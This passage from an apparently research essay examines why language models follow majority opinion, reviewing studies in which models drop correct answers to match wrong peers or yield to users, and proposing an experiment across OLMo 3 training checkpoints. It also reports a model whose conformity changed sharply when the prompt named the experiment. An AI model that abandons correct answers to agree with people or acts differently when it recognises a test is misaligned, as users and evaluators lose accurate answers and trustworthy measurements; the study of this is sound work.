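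When four peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models changed 22.8% of their correct answers on MMLU, 54.8% on GPQA (hard science questions), and 71.0% on SimpleQA (obscure facts). At least 84% of the changed answers matched the peers' answer. Peers who claimed to be certain persuaded the models less than peers who just stated the answer, while peers who gave a one-line reason persuaded them slightly more on MMLU. Both effects are consistent with models looking for evidence in what peers say.

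Hussain and Nielbo then tried six remedies, including the double-checking request and the independent personas from BenchForm. Five of them asked for an immediate answer, and their results fell close to a straight line, with receptivity falling as resistance rose. Double-checking raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. The researchers wrote a remedy to favour neither side, which asked the model to change its answer only for a reason it could name, and its result fell on the same line.

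In the Bayesian example, four independent peers who are each right 60% of the time give odds of about 5 to 1 for their shared answer, so a model that is 80% sure of its own answer (odds of 4 to 1) should just about switch. This holds whether the peers are right or wrong, because their agreement looks the same to the model in both cases. An instruction can change how much weight the model gives the peers, but the model can't use it to work out which groups to believe.

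The sixth remedy was to have the model reason before answering. On the MMLU subjects where these models can reliably derive the answer, this raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. Working out the answer gave the model evidence that didn't depend on its peers. On GPQA and SimpleQA, where these models often can't derive the answer, reasoning had the same trade-off as the other remedies.

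More accurate models yielded to the majority less on MMLU (a correlation of −0.64), and the number of parameters made no difference. In the consensus experiments, however, more capable models followed the majority more closely. The two findings are compatible if capable models are better both at answering questions and at using a list. On MMLU they have a firm answer of their own to weigh against the group's, but when choosing between k and z they have only the list. Emergent computation predicts this pattern, but a model that learned to follow others from human writing or from raters would also follow them most where it had no answer of its own.

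## Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers have varied the size of a majority, taken the people out of a list, and followed models from one training stage to the next, but apparently nobody has done all three in one experiment on group opinion. Until someone does, a high β in a finished model will fit all four explanations.

### Controls without people

The closest thing to a non-social control is Hu and Qu's comparison, in which bare, anonymous assertions overturned more right answers than the same assertions from numbered people. Their other conditions measured effects that such a control has to rule out. Models dropped 19.7% of their right answers after six neutral reminders to read the question carefully, compared with 10.3% after a plain request to double-check, so extra text has an effect of its own. They dropped only 15.2% after six lines asserting an option that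 didn't exist. They dropped far more when a wrong answer appeared in a document with no speaker: 67.7% for a corrupted log, 74.8% for an unknown webpage and 80.4% for a retrieved reference.

In a separate test on two of the models, Hu and Qu changed only the clause that introduced the six lines. The models dropped 91.5% of their right answers when the lines came from "a person" and 85.3% when they came from "a database". This six-point gap is probably the best existing estimate of what a human source adds. It is hard to apply to k and z, because a database may well contain the right answer to a factual question. The lists were also either unanimous or evenly split, and all six models were post-trained.

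Yao and colleagues came closest to varying both the source of a claim and the stage of training in one experiment. Some of the sentences they showed to their 13 checkpoints had little or no social content, such as "One of the listed options is B", a description of a note lying on a desk, or a statement that the speaker had picked an option at random. But each prompt contained only one such sentence, so the experiment couldn't test the effect of a majority.

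The size of the majority is easy to vary. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told a small post-trained Qwen model how many of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Boston. They tried every number from 0 to 10 and used the model's token scores to calculate the probability of "ADOPT" against "DECLINE". The probability of "ADOPT" rose along an S-shaped curve as more peers accepted. For a plausible forecast, it reached 50% with three expert peers or about nine unreliable ones, but the curves nearly coincided once the researchers shifted each by its own 50% threshold.

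In the formula for P(m), the source of the forecast changed the bias h but barely changed the steepness β. That may be because the remaining peers had no opinion, so all the pressure was towards one option. When friends are divided between k and z, a label that applies to every friend can't favour either letter, so any effect it has must appear in β. An experimenter who changes the wording therefore has to fit both h and β.

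### A proposed experiment

The following design is a proposal, not a published study. It uses OLMo 3 7B, whose training data and checkpoints are public. It would test the model at the end of the first pretraining stage, after mid-training, after SFT, after DPO, and in its final form. The first checkpoint matters because instruction data first enter during mid-training. Huang and Cai note that the Instruct model's SFT stage starts from the SFT checkpoint of Think, its reasoning counterpart, so that checkpoint should be included as a sixth.

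Every list has 50 lines in the format of the consensus experiments, each with a random code and a letter, such as "X7v k". Only the heading changes:

- In the social version, each line shows a friend and the letter that friend supports.
- In the non-social version, each line shows a numbered ball drawn from an urn and the letter on it.

The codes serve as names in one version and as ball numbers in the other, so all 50 lines can stay the same. After the list comes one of four instructions:

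1. Choose a letter.
2. Predict the letter on the next line.
3. Name the more common letter.
4. The lines above have nothing to do with your choice. Choose a letter.

When De Marzo and colleagues removed the friends from their prompt, they also asked the model for a count instead of a choice. Testing each of the two headings with each of the four instructions would separate the effects of these changes. The most informative condition is probably the urn with the plain instruction to choose. That prompt contains no opinions to agree with and requires no prediction, so a β well above zero would be hard to attribute to a habit of pleasing people or to imitation of human conformity.

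The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the experimenter reads the probabilities of k and z at that point, rescaled to add up to one. All checkpoints get the same plain text. Dhayalkar, who also read a model's stated beliefs from token probabilities, got the same value to within 0.005 when he repeated a measurement, so each new data point needs a new list.

The experimenter should average probabilities, not log-odds, over lists before fitting the curve. Suppose that at m = 0.2 a model gives the majority letter a 99% chance on 70% of the lists and a 1% chance on the other 30%. Its average probability is about 70%, which corresponds to a β of 2.1. Its average log-odds are 1.84, which would give a β of 4.6. If training then doubled the log-odds on every list, the β from average log-odds would double to 9.2, although the model still favoured the same letter on each list. Post-training pushes models'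 probabilities closer to 0 or 1, so averaging log-odds could show a large rise in majority-following when hardly any choices had changed.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | β at the base checkpoint | β after post-training | Friends compared with urn | Result that would count most against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people in pretraining text | Already high | Changes little | Higher for friends, from the base model on | The same β for friends and urn in the base model |
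| Post-training that rewards agreement | Low | Rises, mainly at the DPO stage | Rises more for friends | A β as high in the base model as in the final one |
| The wording of the prompt | Depends on the instruction | Depends on the instruction | Depends on the instruction | The same β under all the instructions to choose or predict |
| Emergent computation | Present, perhaps weak | May rise as the model gets better at using lists | Equal, and both fall when copying heads are off | A β for friends that survives when the one for the urn disappears |

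Two milder versions of these explanations make different predictions. If pretraining taught models only to continue lists, the pattern should look like emergent computation, with a β near 1 in the base model. If SFT taught them to use whatever is in the prompt, β should rise during SFT for both kinds of list and fall to about zero when the prompt includes a statement that the lines are irrelevant.

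Before switching off copying heads, the experimenter should choose them using a task that has nothing to do with friends, such as continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. The experimenter can then switch them off and check whether β falls for both lists. Switching off the same number of random heads gives a baseline. If the model can no longer name the more common letter or answer ordinary questions, the damage is too general to learn much from the result.

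Even a selective effect doesn't establish what the disabled heads do. Quirke disabled five heads in a Qwen model, which cut the probability of the right answer about 6.5-fold on problems about clock times but at most 1.6-fold on other kinds of problem. Yet the leading head carried general context from the prompt, not the operation itself. Similarly, a fall in β would show that majority-following depends on the copying heads, but not that copying is all they do.

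### When causes combine

More than one explanation may well be partly right, and the crossed design can detect that. Suppose β in the base model is 0.8 for both friends and the urn. If β is 2.4 for both in the final model, post-training has made the model respond more strongly to lists in general. If β is 2.4 for friends but still 0.8 for the urn, post-training has added an effect specific to opinions.

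The results are harder to interpret if β rises from 1.2 to 3.6 for friends and from 0.8 to 2.4 for the urn between the base model and the final model. The ratio stays at 1.5, but the difference grows from 0.4 to 1.2, which on its own would suggest that post-training had a social effect. A simpler reading is that pretraining made the model respond somewhat more to friends, and post-training then tripled its response to both. Ratios are therefore the better measure of whether two causes interact, as long as every β is clearly above zero. Near zero, ratios become unstable and differences are safer.

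The effect of the instructions can also depend on training. For example, the base model might have a β of 1 whether or not the prompt calls the list irrelevant, while the final model has a β of 0 when the prompt calls it irrelevant and 3 when it doesn't. Post-training would then have taught the model to use the instruction to decide whether the list counts, so neither the prompt nor training alone would explain the result.

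Interactions between heading and instruction provide evidence about emergent computation. A model that only copies should have about the same β for the urn whether it is asked to choose a letter or predict the next one. A model that uses the list as evidence should follow the urn's majority closely when asked to predict, because the majority letter is then the best guess, and ignore it when asked to choose.

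### How many lists

At m = 0.2 (30 letters against 20), a β of 1 gives the majority letter a probability of 59.9% and a β of 2 gives it 69.0%. To tell two probabilities p₁ and p₂ apart, each condition needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent queries, where 1.96 is the value for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 the value for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists). Here that is 7.85 × 0.454 / 0.0913², or about 430. The formula assumes that each query yields a single k or z. Averaging probabilities can't be noisier than that, so 430 lists are enough in the worst case, where the model is almost certain about each list.

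Other majorities can be much more efficient, depending on how steep the curve is.

| Majority | Lists per condition to tell β = 1 from β = 2 | Lists per condition to tell β = 3 from β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 20 (m = 0.2) | 430 | 620 |
| 35 to 15 (m = 0.4) | 140 | 460 |
| 40 to 10 (m = 0.6) | 90 | 785 |

Large majorities work well for shallow curves but badly for steep ones, because a model with a β of 3 already sides with a 40-to-10 majority 97% of the time and has little room to go higher. Because the steepness isn't known in advance, it makes sense to spread the lists over several values of m. Including majorities for both letters also separates β from h, which a single value of m can't do. Several points on the curve would also show whether the tanh formula fits a base model.

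With 100 lists at each of six values (m = ±0.2, ±0.6 and ±1), the standard error is about 0.15 for a β of 2 and 0.26 for a β of 3. Six checkpoints, two headings and four instructions make 48 conditions, or 28,800 short prompts, which is a small job for one modern graphics processor. Measuring an interaction, which is a difference between two differences, takes twice as many lists per condition as measuring a single difference of the same size, and eight times as many if the interaction is half as large.

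Using more lists could make the estimate of β at OLMo 3's DPO checkpoint very precise, but with only one training run, the experiment still couldn't show whether DPO would have the same effect with another random seed or another training recipe. Tülu 3 would be an obvious second model to test, because DPO made it give way to users less often but made OLMo 3 do so more often.

### What could go wrong

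The bias towards one letter is a bigger problem here than in the consensus experiments. Swapping the letters at random flattens the curve when the bias is strong, and training can change the bias. After swapping, a base model with a β of 2 and a bias of 0.5 towards k would appear to have a β between 0.8 and 1.4, depending on the majorities in the test. If post-training then removed the bias and changed nothing else, β would seem to rise to 2. The remedy is to fit the curve separately for each assignment of letters, so that h absorbs the bias, and to repeat the test with other pairs of letters.

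List order can also mislead, since models may give more weight to the last few lines. Shuffling every list keeps this from biasing the results in one direction, and it lets the experimenter estimate how much the letter on each line affects the choice. If only the last five lines matter, the model isn't responding to the group as a whole, and it should choose the minority letter when those five lines favour it. Temperature has no effect when the experimenter reads probabilities directly, but published values of β were measured at a low temperature, and any comparison with them has to allow for that.

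A base model may also fail to treat the prompt as a question, so the experimenter should report the combined probability of k and z for every checkpoint. The instruction to name the more common letter can serve as a comprehension check. A checkpoint that fails this check may have a low β only because it didn't follow the instruction.

Finished assistants normally read conversations with special formatting, so plain text is unusual input for them. Researchers should therefore test the released models in both formats. This matters especially for OLMo 3 7B Instruct, because Huang and Cai found that its results in the two formats agreed less well than those of most other released models.

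Some models may recognise the experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports an Asch-style test in which no model conformed at a rate distinguishable from zero when the prompt didn't name the experiment. Naming it changed nothing for two Llama models but greatly changed the behaviour of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the name and a highly agreeable persona, gpt-oss-120B conformed on 96.7% of trials in the original task and 85.8% in a different domain. The consensus experiments have had a good deal of press coverage, so newer models' training data may include descriptions of k, z and the list of friends. Using new letters and a new layout would help rule out recognition, as would testing models whose training data predate those experiments.

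Outside researchers can run only part of the experiment on closed models, whose weights and training data are private. Nine of the ten models in the *Science Advances* study are closed. Researchers can still compare friends with urn draws and try the four instructions on these models, which would test the prompt explanation. But companies rarely release their base checkpoints, and outsiders cannot disable a head or check what the raters rewarded. The open model OLMo 3 7B may have hardly any majority force to explain, since the steepest curves in the *Science Advances* study belonged to large commercial models. A quick test of its final checkpoint should come first, with the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 as an alternative.

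### Changing the training

Comparing checkpoints can only show when β changes. To find the cause, researchers have to change one feature of training and keep the others fixed.

The easiest version needs no new training, because several developers have already post-trained the same base model in different ways. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is the base of Meta's own Instruct model, Tülu 3 and Hermes 3. OLMo 3 7B has Instruct and Think versions, plus five RL-Zero versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. If β were nearly the same in all models built on one base, the post-training recipe would be very unlikely to determine it. If β varied widely among them, pretraining could at most be part of the explanation.

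A stronger test is to swap fine-tuning data between base models, which Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) call cross-tuning in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They studied 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, in which a choice depends on how the same facts are worded. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds for each combination. This produced 12 models, each with a profile of 32 bias scores.

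Models with the same base had more similar profiles than models with the same instruction data. The average distance between profiles was 1.18 within a base and 1.33 between bases. Grouping the models by instruction data gave 1.24 and 1.28, a much smaller gap. When Itzhak and colleagues compared scores for individual scenarios, the instruction data had a detectable effect, but a smaller one than the base. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had fine-tuned.

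A low β in a base model wouldn't rule out pretraining as a cause of majority-following. On a test of belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their usual fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50, and most of the cross-tuned models kept the direction associated with their base. A base model can therefore show almost no bias and still determine the direction of the bias that appears after fine-tuning.

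The experiment is a limited guide to conformity. The two base models differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, so an effect attributed to pretraining could come from any of these differences. Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so their results may understate the effect of full fine-tuning. They also swapped only instruction data and used no preference optimisation.

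Blank and colleagues exchanged preference data, and found that the data mattered more at that stage. Tülu 3's own preference data had slightly lowered how often the model gave way to a user. When they trained its SFT checkpoint on OLMo 3's preference data instead, the rate more than doubled, as it had in OLMo 3. The two studies are compatible because they examined different behaviours and stages. Together they suggest that a cross-tuning experiment on β should exchange the SFT data and the preference data separately.

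Altering the pretraining text would test the imitation account most directly, but pretraining a capable model from scratch is expensive. Altering the mid-training data is a cheaper substitute. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes rerunning OLMo 2's mid-training with altered data in one version and a control version for comparison, followed by post-training with the developer's public scripts almost unchanged. To study majority-following, one version could be trained on stories in which a character goes along with a group, and another on the same stories with the ending changed so that the character holds out. A difference in β between the versions would be good evidence that models learn conformity from text about people. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence against this, since by mid-training a model has already been trained on a vast amount of other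 text about people in groups.

The last test is to post-train a model while neither rewarding nor penalising agreement. The RL-Zero models for maths and code come close, since their rewards depend on solutions to problems, not on anyone's opinion. Of the RL-Zero versions in Huang and Cai's comparison, these two were also the most similar to the base model in which questions they gave way on. Measuring β in the same models would show whether reinforcement learning raises it when agreement is not rewarded.

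Neutral preference data should leave out majorities, draw both responses in each pair from the same model, and prefer the one that a program can verify. Using a single model matters because the student can absorb a teacher's habits even from pairs that never mention them. Adding prompts with divided opinions and preferring the majority answer exactly half the time wouldn't be neutral. In SFT, this would teach the model to choose at random, which pushes β towards zero. In DPO, the contradictory labels would hold the odds of siding with the majority where they started, and so would block a rise from any other cause. If β rose after training on the neutral data, a reward for agreement couldn't be the reason. If it rose only with ordinary preference data, that would be the first direct evidence from a group for the post-training explanation.
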